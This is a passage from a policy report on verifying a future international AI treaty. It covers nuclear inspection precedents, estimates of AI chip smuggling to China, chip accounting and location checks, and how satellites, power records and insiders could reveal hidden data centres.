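In most of these cases, a person or an intelligence agency provided the lead, and inspectors or scientists confirmed it. Leads and confirmation are still normally split this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no comprehensive process for the IAEA to detect undeclared sites on its own, and concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable. Intelligence agencies also need the IAEA, because other governments have little reason to trust a rival's spies and find an inspector's sample much easier to believe.

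The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) distinguishes direct evidence, meaning the hidden weapons or material themselves, from circumstantial evidence. Pasechnik's testimony and the Sverdlovsk deaths were circumstantial, and the Soviet Union could go on denying its biological weapons programme for years, whereas it could not deny that a 30-storey radar existed.

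Inspections at declared nuclear sites have a strong record. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site covered by the IAEA's standard agreements. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret sites while under agreements designed to check what states had declared. Strict monitoring of declared data centres would probably also lead cheaters to build secret ones.

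The failure in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement and lets the IAEA visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and take samples almost anywhere. Inspectors used it to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, though it is unclear how long after the work took place. The protocol has had few other tests, and doubts can still take a long time to resolve. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both the protocol and the safeguards agreement.

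Inspectors verifying an AI treaty would lack some of this evidence. Uranium particles can remain on a wall for years, but a training run leaves nothing comparable in the building once operators have erased the files and removed the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers covert AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. Human sources would remain more useful than physical traces, since a hidden project still needs people who understand what it is doing. False declarations could also still expose a cheater. A chip register might contradict sales records, for example, much as North Korea's false plutonium declaration contradicted the physical evidence.

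Of everything in the arms control record, the incentives may apply least to AI. Daley regards the analogy between arms control and AI as "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were equally matched and equally vulnerable. Governments may never accept that about AI if they think the winner will gain a lasting monopoly.

### Violations that nobody found

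A list of exposed violations leaves out the most successful ones. Suppose ten states start hidden projects in the same year. Five are careless, and their projects are discovered after two years. The other five are careful, and their projects would stay hidden for 20. A historian who looks back after ten years would find only the first five cases and calculate an average lag of two years, although the average for all ten is 11.

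*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* acknowledges that some successful nuclear programmes may still be secret, but gives reasons to think that few are. States often build bombs to deter others, which works only if the others know about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Still, two of the ten states widely believed to have built nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, did not announce it promptly. Experts still disagree about whether a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979 was a nuclear test.

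These reasons are weaker for AI. A government could secretly use a model for cyberattacks or further research, and would often gain more by not revealing it.

Other biases make past lags look too long. Intelligence agencies may know of a violation for years before the public does, as they did with Fordow. Cases also become famous partly because they lasted a long time. An attempt that ended after three months because of a private warning might never become well known, and monitoring that deters a violation leaves no case to count. The six well-known cases can show that lags of ten years or more are possible, but not how common they are.

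### Chip smuggling to China

Chip smuggling is the closest available test of how long violations involving AI hardware stay hidden. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought there was little smuggling yet but expected more. By the summer of 2024, reporters had found dozens of Chinese dealers openly offering banned chips. The existence of a substantial trade was therefore established in less than two years, though its size is still uncertain.

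The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It starts from the fact that smugglers have to divert each chip from a legitimate supply chain and then pass it to a buyer in China. Estimates of how many chips are diverted and how many reach Chinese buyers should therefore roughly agree.

Epoch AI collected the diversion cases alleged in indictments and press reports for 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China, though they state explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported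 at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may or may not be in China, so the model uses a range from zero to all of them.

Epoch AI then adjusts for false reports and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form, the estimate is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is accurate / share that is detected.

Adjusting the 282,000 chips by Epoch AI's middle values for accuracy (80%) and detection (24.5%) gives about 920,000. Further discounts for chips that may not have reached China lower the median to about 530,000.

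The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI bases it partly on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and treats anything from about 10% to 80% as plausible. The estimate varies eightfold across that range. The rate is higher than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments, though for a treaty such discoveries would often come too late.

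The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the model uses 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumes that about 82% of the chips pass through dealers, so it then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Smuggled to China through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
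| Diversion estimate | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale estimate | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined estimate | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

In the combined median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, they would be the majority of China's compute. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on press reports and they share five cases. Averaging the two also narrows the combined range.

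Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 and arrived at a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's and the resale half of Epoch AI's model both build on the CNAS method.

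Trade and procurement records show the routes better than the amounts. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report from the American investigative nonprofit C4ADS, describes three of them:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Little-known suppliers bundled the chips into much larger contracts.
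- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has a web of owners who may have ties to China.

The first two routes total about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and says the findings almost certainly understate the trade. Open records can reveal that a route exists, but prosecutors, reporters and Nvidia's stock checks uncovered the large cases.

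### From smuggling to a treaty

Some of the smugglers' methods would work just as well against a treaty. They set up shell companies abroad, move goods through third countries and relabel servers as tea or toys. A single inspection may not stop them. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia required its staff to visit the site and check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips among those smuggled to China. If the staff were checking only the installation, they had little reason to ask whether the servers would stay there.

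Enforcement has also been weak. CNAS calculates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what the US export control agency spends on enforcement in a year. A treaty with a larger enforcement budget could do better.

The biggest difference is that export controls are an American rule that China never accepted. No inspectors look for banned chips in China, and selling them there is legal, so dealers can advertise. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Under a treaty, Chinese police and customs officers would have to look for hidden chips, and foreign inspectors could follow up leads. The trade would be harder to run, but dealers would also stop advertising, and researchers would lose the evidence behind the resale estimate.

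The smugglers were also mostly firms and brokers out for profit, with many separate customers. Spread among those customers, 660,000 H100-equivalents are far less dangerous than the same amount of compute in one secret project. A government that wanted such a project could gather chips already in the country, without dealing with foreign suppliers or leaving a trail of invoices, and could use its security service to keep the project secret. The smuggling figures are therefore better evidence about private cheating, which a cooperative Chinese government could help to stop, than about cheating by the government itself.

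Past smuggling would also complicate the start of a treaty. China's first register of chips would have to include the smuggled ones, and the United States does not know whether they amount to 290,000 or 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If China declared 500,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, American analysts could not tell from these estimates whether the list was complete or left out another million.

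## Undeclared chips: how many could go missing and how they could be tracked

To judge whether a register of chips is complete, inspectors need a second figure to compare it with. Chip accounting supplies one by working out how many chips a country should have:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Inspectors then count the chips they can find. The IAEA accounts for plutonium in the same way and calls the difference between the records and the count "material unaccounted for". The table gives one year of figures for an imaginary state.

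| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Made at home | + 100,000 |
| Imported | + 400,000 |
| Exported | − 50,000 |
| Scrapped | − 60,000 |
| Expected stock | 1,390,000 |
| Counted by inspectors | 1,383,000 |
| Missing | 7,000 |

The missing chips are only 0.5% of the expected stock. Typing errors, theft or a hidden project could explain them, and the accounts alone don't show which. If the chips were all in one hidden cluster, they could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft in about four days.

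### From the factory to the scrapheap

Chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. One wafer holds about 60 dies (the individual pieces of silicon) as large as an H100's, and some of them are defective. Nobody outside the factory knows exactly how many, so a factory could report some working dies as defective. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers and 72% of the dies work. If it reports 70%, it hides 12,000 working dies. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the rejects and watching the factory destroy them.

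They could also compare the records of different suppliers. An H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make. If those companies delivered 550,000 stacks and the assembler reports 100,000 finished chips, 50,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 10,000 more chips. MIRI's draft would have inspectors monitor production from the first stage and follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. It is easiest to start counting at the factories, because there are few of them and millions of chips.

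Sales records then show who has the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying and enforcing an AI agreement, estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced so far to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million, or 5% of all chips produced, unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips, and only if one party owned every untraced chip.

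The ceiling holds only if the recorded owners are the real ones. Huawei bought more than two million advanced dies through shell companies, according to *The H20 Problem*, an analysis by the American think tank IFP. TSMC, which made the dies, could have counted every one correctly and still recorded the wrong customer. The United States has since introduced a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more closely.

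Spending could also reveal a hidden project, because such a project is expensive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for unexplained purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre parts. They think agencies could be ready to do this in less than a year. A state that already owns the chips would make fewer purchases for agencies to detect, though it would still have to buy cooling equipment and transformers.

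Once a state has declared its chips, inspectors can test the register by checking a small random sample. Suppose it lists a million chips, but 10,000 are missing from their declared locations. With the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would need about 29,500 checks for the same chance. They have to announce their choices at the last moment, so that the owner can't move chips into the racks to be inspected.

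A printed serial number is weak evidence of a chip's identity, because anyone can print another. Many modern chips contain a secret cryptographic key and can prove their identity by signing a message with it. Inspectors could also run a short test calculation to check that a server contains working chips of the declared type. Checking a sample in these ways can show that the registered chips exist, but only comparing the register with production and sales can suggest that chips are missing from it.

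After inspectors have counted the chips, they can use seals and cameras to avoid a full recount at every visit. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a rack, and a camera covers the doors. Ten thousand H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes, so moving them would be conspicuous. But a person can carry a single module by hand, so inspectors have to seal the servers as well as the building. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they must recount the chips it covered.

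Scher and Thiergart expect physical chips to be much easier to protect from theft than the parameters and algorithms stored alongside them. They think present security may be good enough if countries cooperate on it. But ordinary security guards work for the chips' owner, who under a treaty may be the one diverting them, so inspectors need their own seals and cameras.

Chips in transit are harder to watch. If each chip spends two weeks travelling every two years, about 2% of the world's chips are in transit at any time, or nearly four million if the world has 200 million. Sender and recipient should both report each shipment, and inspectors should investigate when the reports don't match or the shipment arrives late.

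A cheater's simplest excuse for a missing chip is that it failed and was scrapped. Suppose owners reported that 5% of 200 million chips, or ten million, failed each year. If one in ten of those reports were false, a million working chips would disappear from the register in a year. Inspectors could not rely on photographs and paperwork to prevent this. They would have to see each dead chip, match its identity to the register and watch it being destroyed.

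### Why half a percent matters

Accounting for 99.5% of chips would not be enough for treaty inspectors. Plan A assumes there will be 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, so the missing 0.5% would be one million, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

The type of error matters as well as its size. If clerks overlooked or double-counted 0.5% of the chips at random, the mistakes would mostly cancel out, and the world total would typically be wrong by only about 1,000 chips. Errors that are always in the same direction, such as understated factory output, do not cancel out, and a cheater would look for more of them.

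Even harmless mistakes take time to clear up. A million doubtful chip entries would correspond to 125,000 eight-chip servers. If each investigator could resolve ten servers a day, 50 investigators would need about a year to get through them. During that year, a cheater's missing chips would be among the cases waiting to be checked. Good record-keeping would therefore shorten the detection lag even if it never revealed cheating directly.

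### Chips hidden before the treaty

The hardest chips to find are those that a state sets aside before it signs the treaty. At that point, its staff have no violation to report, foreign inspectors have no right to enter, and sellers may have no duty to keep records. The state first violates the treaty when it leaves the chips off its opening register, and by then the evidence of where they went may be a year old.

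A state would also have plenty of warning, because negotiations take months or years and the limits under discussion would probably leak. Similarly, according to IFP, plans for American controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of memory. It did so openly enough for others to notice afterwards, but by then the memory was already in China.

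Plan A estimates how much compute China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a competent effort a year before the deal and that the American government carries out Plan A's policies competently. The forecasters give an 80% chance that the effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

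One reader of the plan cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project. A forecaster replied that this figure did not yet account for the chance of detection. The scenario branch in which China cheats uses a smaller stock of about 500,000. These numbers describe different things, so averaging them would not be meaningful. The forecasters also expect more chances to discover the project after the chips are diverted, since its staff would have to install them and run them for years.

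Given the two assumptions about competence, the estimate applies to a monitoring system that works roughly as its designers intend. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not expect governments to follow it. In AI 2040's list of further work, Thomas Larsen writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

Present records would not support such a low estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves a million or so chips unaccounted for, about 5% of the total and more than three times Plan A's upper figure of 1.4%. Most of them are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners have never published their purchases. A treaty would oblige those owners to do so, but until they did, a cheater could hide chips among the many that were unaccounted for.

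The width of the range matters too. The group's best guess is that an intelligence explosion goes six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If that relationship held for small hidden projects, one with 1.4% of the world's compute would work about eight times as fast as one with 0.1%, so monitoring that is fast enough for the smaller project might be far too slow for the larger one.

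Governments could make the opening count easier by keeping better records now. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year and reliable tracking starts two years before a treaty, three-quarters of the chips that exist at signature will have been made after tracking began. Accounting for the remaining quarter would still require old invoices, customs records and interviews. One question on Larsen's list is what governments or companies could do in the near term to make covert projects much less viable, and early tracking is an obvious candidate.

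An amnesty could help inspectors account for the older chips. Many owners of smuggled chips are companies that bought them for ordinary business and have no interest in a secret state project. If declaring the chips meant losing them or going to prison, these owners would hide them, and inspectors would have to search for thousands of small stocks as well as the one held for a secret project. Letting owners keep using declared chips under supervision would leave fewer places to search, but it would also reward past smuggling, which the US government would dislike.

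### How a hidden stock shrinks

Chips wear out, and a hidden project can't easily order replacements. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year, a stock of N₀ falls after t years to

N₀ × (1 − f)^t.

The table starts with a million hidden chips and shows how many would still work.

| Yearly losses | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 903,000 | 774,000 | 599,000 |
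| 10% | 810,000 | 590,000 | 349,000 |
| 20% | 640,000 | 328,000 | 107,000 |

Nobody has published good figures on how many chips fail over ten years, partly because companies usually replace them long before then. One commenter on Plan A believed most chips break after about five years of use, which would mean losses of at least 13% a year. A project could slow the losses by running its chips gently or repairing them with parts from failed ones, and chips in storage would last longer still.

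To keep a million chips working with losses of 10% a year, the project would need 100,000 new ones annually. Each purchase or diversion would give the other parties another chance to notice. Monitoring new production helps even against a stock that predates the treaty, because it cuts off the supply of replacements.

Hidden chips also become obsolete, even if they keep working. A five-year-old chip does as many operations per second as it did when new, but newer chips do more with the same electricity. If a hidden site can draw only 50 megawatts without attracting attention, using old chips will limit how much computing it can do. The hidden stock also matters less as the legal stock grows. A million hidden H100-equivalents would equal 0.5% of a legal stock of 200 million, but only about 0.03% if the legal stock then doubled every year for four years, even if none of the hidden chips failed.

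Plan A relies on growth in the legal chip stock to make hidden chips less important. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the legal stock would not keep growing relative to the hidden stock, so hidden chips would become less important only as they wore out.

### Checking location by the speed of light

Inspectors can't watch every declared chip in person, but some chips can provide evidence of their location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, while the server measures how long the exchange takes. Because the number is random, the chip can't compute its response in advance, and the signature identifies the chip.

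No signal can outrun light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second. If the exchange takes a time t, the chip can be no further from the server than

d = 300,000 km/s × t / 2.

A reply after one millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Inspectors should still use 150 kilometres as their limit, in case a cheater has built a faster link.

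A cheater can delay a chip's reply to make it seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive early. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip isn't in Hong Kong, but one that takes 40 milliseconds proves very little, since the chip could be in Singapore with a slow connection. Using several servers narrows the area, because each reply time sets a maximum distance from that server and the chip has to be within all of them.

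Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 3,300 square kilometres, an area larger than Luxembourg. This is good enough for export controls, which usually depend on which country a chip is in, but treaty inspectors would need to know which building it is in. A state could move chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse across town, and the servers could not detect the move.

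Location checks, however, would be fast. MIRI's draft requires states to update their registers at least every 90 days, so a chip removed at a random moment would be gone for 45 days on average before the next update was due. A daily location signal could reveal its absence within a day. Inspectors would then have to decide which absences matter. If 1% of a million chips were offline in a given week because of repairs or network faults, inspectors would have 10,000 missing signals to explain.

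The distance limit also applies only to whatever device holds the key. If engineers extracted the key from a chip, they could leave a small device near the server to give the right answers while the chip worked somewhere else. Voltgrid News reports that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. Governments are the most likely to have the laboratories and patience for this, so location checks are weakest against the potential cheaters that most concern a treaty.

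A chip's correct location doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model or who is using it, which matters when customers rent computing power from another country. A chip that nobody registered will never receive a request to reply, so the lack of a reply won't raise an alarm.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. In December 2025 it was an optional software update that measured signal delays and could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips (neoclouds). Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by American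 export officials.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, far fewer than the 20.2 million in *How to Catch a GPU*. Nvidia did not say when the new requirement starts or which models it covers. Voltgrid News reports that the signed replies work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. H100s and older chips, which make up much of the stock that someone might already have hidden, would have to be tracked another way. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that its products are where they should be.

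The US Congress is considering making such checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips so officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and could choose among methods including site inspections, company statements and timed signals.

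The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account more believable, at least for newer chips.

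Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill lists "periodic" inspections as one acceptable method but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could temporarily return its missing servers. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also considers the one-year deadline too long. The Commerce Department could fix both problems by acting early and making its inspections unpredictable.

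The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of measures to restrict chip sales to China. It does not say whether the Chip Security Act is one of them.

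Even if it passes, the act would cover only part of what a treaty needs. It applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not track the much larger stock inside the United States. China would have little reason to accept a system that located its chips but not American ones. The act could still be useful preparation, since it would give companies experience with large-scale location checks and show how often the checks raise false alarms.

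### Chips made in China

Most of these methods depend on foreign companies' sales records. For chips that Chinese firms design and make in China, the factory, the seller and the buyer are all under the government that inspectors are checking. If all three report the same false figure, comparing their records will not expose it.

Huawei's output is still fairly small. US officials estimated that it could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and its expected output for 2026 is only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. But Huawei also bought two million or more dies through shell companies. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so these could make about a million chips before assembly losses, five times the estimate for 2025. An inspector who looked only at Chinese factory output would miss all of these chips.

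Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by comparing China's declared AI chips with the high-bandwidth memory that foreign firms had sold it, since Chinese firms were not yet mass-producing this memory in 2025. Huawei's stockpile would make the comparison less precise, and the check will become less useful as Chinese memory production grows.

After that, inspectors would have to rely on access to the factories. They could meter the lithography machines, which print the circuits, and count the wafers going in, but they would also need to know what share of the dies work, which is a commercial secret and can change quickly. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each, makes 120,000 usable dies if 20% of them work. If engineers raise the share to 40% and keep reporting 20%, another 120,000 dies go undeclared every month. Inspectors who monitored only the machines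 and raw materials would see no change, so they need to be present when the factory tests and packages its chips.

A state might also build a secret factory, but this would be far harder than hiding chips because the buildings are large and the most advanced equipment comes from a handful of suppliers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture, and doubt that a country could easily build state-of-the-art production without them. Treaty partners could keep track of where these people work. If dozens of lithography engineers left their jobs within a few months and nobody knew where they had gone, inspectors would have reason to investigate years before the first chip was finished.

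China would want equivalent access to the factories that supply the United States, the most important of which are in Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and objects to agreements that treat it as a separate state. Negotiators would therefore need a legal arrangement for inspecting TSMC that Beijing, Taipei and Washington could all accept, perhaps an agreement with the company itself.

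## Hidden data centres: what satellites, power records and insiders could reveal

To use hidden chips, a cheater needs a building, electricity, cooling and staff, and each gives other governments something to look for. How much they find depends largely on whether the chips are in one large site or spread over many small ones.

### How much power a large site draws

MIRI's highest guess is that 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a serious search. Suppose a government puts them all in one place. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database of large AI sites, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis with 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power. IT power includes servers and networking as well as chips, but not cooling. Colossus 2 therefore needs about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, and the hidden site would need

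500,000 × 0.85 kW = 425 MW.

Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, which brings the total to between 510 and 640 megawatts, or roughly 550.

An aluminium smelter that makes about 340,000 tonnes a year draws about as much power as the hidden site would. Smelting a tonne takes around 14 megawatt-hours, so the plant averages about 550 megawatts. Steel needs much less electricity. Melting a tonne of scrap in an electric furnace takes about half a megawatt-hour, so a mill that makes a million tonnes a year averages 57 megawatts, about a tenth of what the hidden site would draw.

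A hidden project using China's weaker chips would draw more power, which would make it easier to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 1,050 megawatts before cooling, slightly more than the largest site in the database.

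The methods differ widely in the size of site they can detect and the stage at which they could expose a project. The sizes in the table are rough because there is no public record of anyone testing these methods against a hidden AI site.

| Channel | Size of site needed | How often it gives new data | Innocent look-alikes | Stage it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | 50–100 MW | Every few days at low resolution; to order at high resolution | Warehouses, factories, ordinary data centres | Mostly building |
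| Thermal images | Tens of megawatts | About weekly from public satellites | Smelters, factories, power plants | Operation |
| Electricity records | Tens of megawatts with local data, many gigawatts with national data | Continuously for the grid operator, monthly or yearly for outsiders | Smelters, cryptocurrency mines | Operation, and the grid connection before it |
| Equipment purchases | Tens of megawatts | Whenever suppliers report | Ordinary data centres, factories, hospitals | Building |
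| Financial and customs records | Tens of millions of dollars | Weeks to months after a deal | Ordinary trade and investment | Building |
| Intercepted communications | Any | Unpredictable | Legal AI work | Either |
| Whistleblowers | Any, though more staff helps | Unpredictable | Mistakes and grudges | Either |
| Challenge inspections | Any, once there is a suspect address | Limited by a quota | Few, once inspectors are inside | Either |

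### Optical and thermal images

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation outside a building help distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit. They use the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers use. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

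Power gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips unless analysts know the chip type. The 425 megawatts in the example could run 500,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency, but only about 200,000 at Horinger's.

Optical images are best at detecting construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows this with a 100-megawatt project at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Once a site is running, little changes on the outside except the cars in the car park.

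A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In Epoch AI's data, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days with ten-metre pixels, and anyone can download the images. They would pass over a two-year build some 146 times, so analysts would have plenty of pictures even in a cloudy region. But analysts might have no reason to look at that building site among thousands of others, and the Federation considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

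A project that moves into an existing building skips most of the visible construction. xAI set up its first Colossus cluster in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in about four months, but the power equipment still stood outside. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35. However, someone had commissioned that flight specifically to check.

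Thermal images show whether a site is running, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. At Ajman, 100 megawatts spread over 100,000 square metres would release a kilowatt of heat per square metre, about as strong as midday sunshine, day and night. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because this heat is hard to mask, though a builder could put the site underground or release the heat somewhere less conspicuous. Smelters are just as hot, so heat alone would not identify a data centre. The American Landsat satellites, whose images are also public, record heat in pixels 100 metres across and pass over about every eight days. Their images could reveal a large site in open country, but a small one in an industrial district would be hard to pick out.

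### What Epoch AI has found so far

Epoch AI's database is the best public evidence of what these methods can find. It started in November 2025 with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). By 3 December the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

That share is not a detection rate, because most of these companies weren't hiding their data centres. Epoch AI usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or somebody else's database, then uses images to find the exact place. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, its researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A secret project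 would not provide such a news story. But Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and an intelligence agency has better satellites and more analysts, so the half missing from Epoch AI's data includes many sites that a government could find easily.

Amazon's standard data centre is harder to recognise because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together hold a significant amount of compute.

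The database covers China less thoroughly. Most of its entries are American, and much of its detail comes from building and air-quality permits that American local governments put online. Chinese substations are also often inside buildings, which hides one of the three visible features.

Builders began clearing land at the Horinger site in October 2023, after an official ceremony. From satellite images, including seven at high resolution, Epoch AI concluded that two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI and that the first building was running by 11 June 2025. Part of the evidence was coloured smears on the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning when the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI published its report on the site in November 2026, 17 months after June 2025, but it had only recently begun to cover other countries, so the delay is a poor guide to how fast a dedicated search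 would be. The site was also not secret, and it has only 7% of Colossus 2's compute.

Nobody outside government seems able to add up the rest of China's sites with confidence. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk can only hope that the United States secretly maintains a credible estimate.

### Electricity, equipment and money

Grid operators know where power goes from minute to minute, but a foreign government may see only national or regional totals. Epoch AI (2025) equates 30 gigawatts to about 2.5% of China's average grid load, which implies a load of about 1,200 gigawatts. The 550-megawatt site would be less than 0.05% of that, too small to notice in a national total. Economists have used electricity figures to question China's reported growth, but they were looking for errors across a whole economy. To find one site, an agency would need local grid records, obtained through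 the treaty or by spying. A site with its own power plant might not appear in grid records.

A cheater could claim that a hidden data centre was an aluminium smelter, since both draw heavy, steady power. But a smelter drawing 550 megawatts would take in nearly 1,900 tonnes of alumina a day and ship out about half as much aluminium. If no trains came, the electricity records would be hard to explain. A cryptocurrency mine would be a better excuse because it uses no raw materials and needs similar cooling to a data centre. But inspectors could ask for the results of the mining, which they can check almost instantly.

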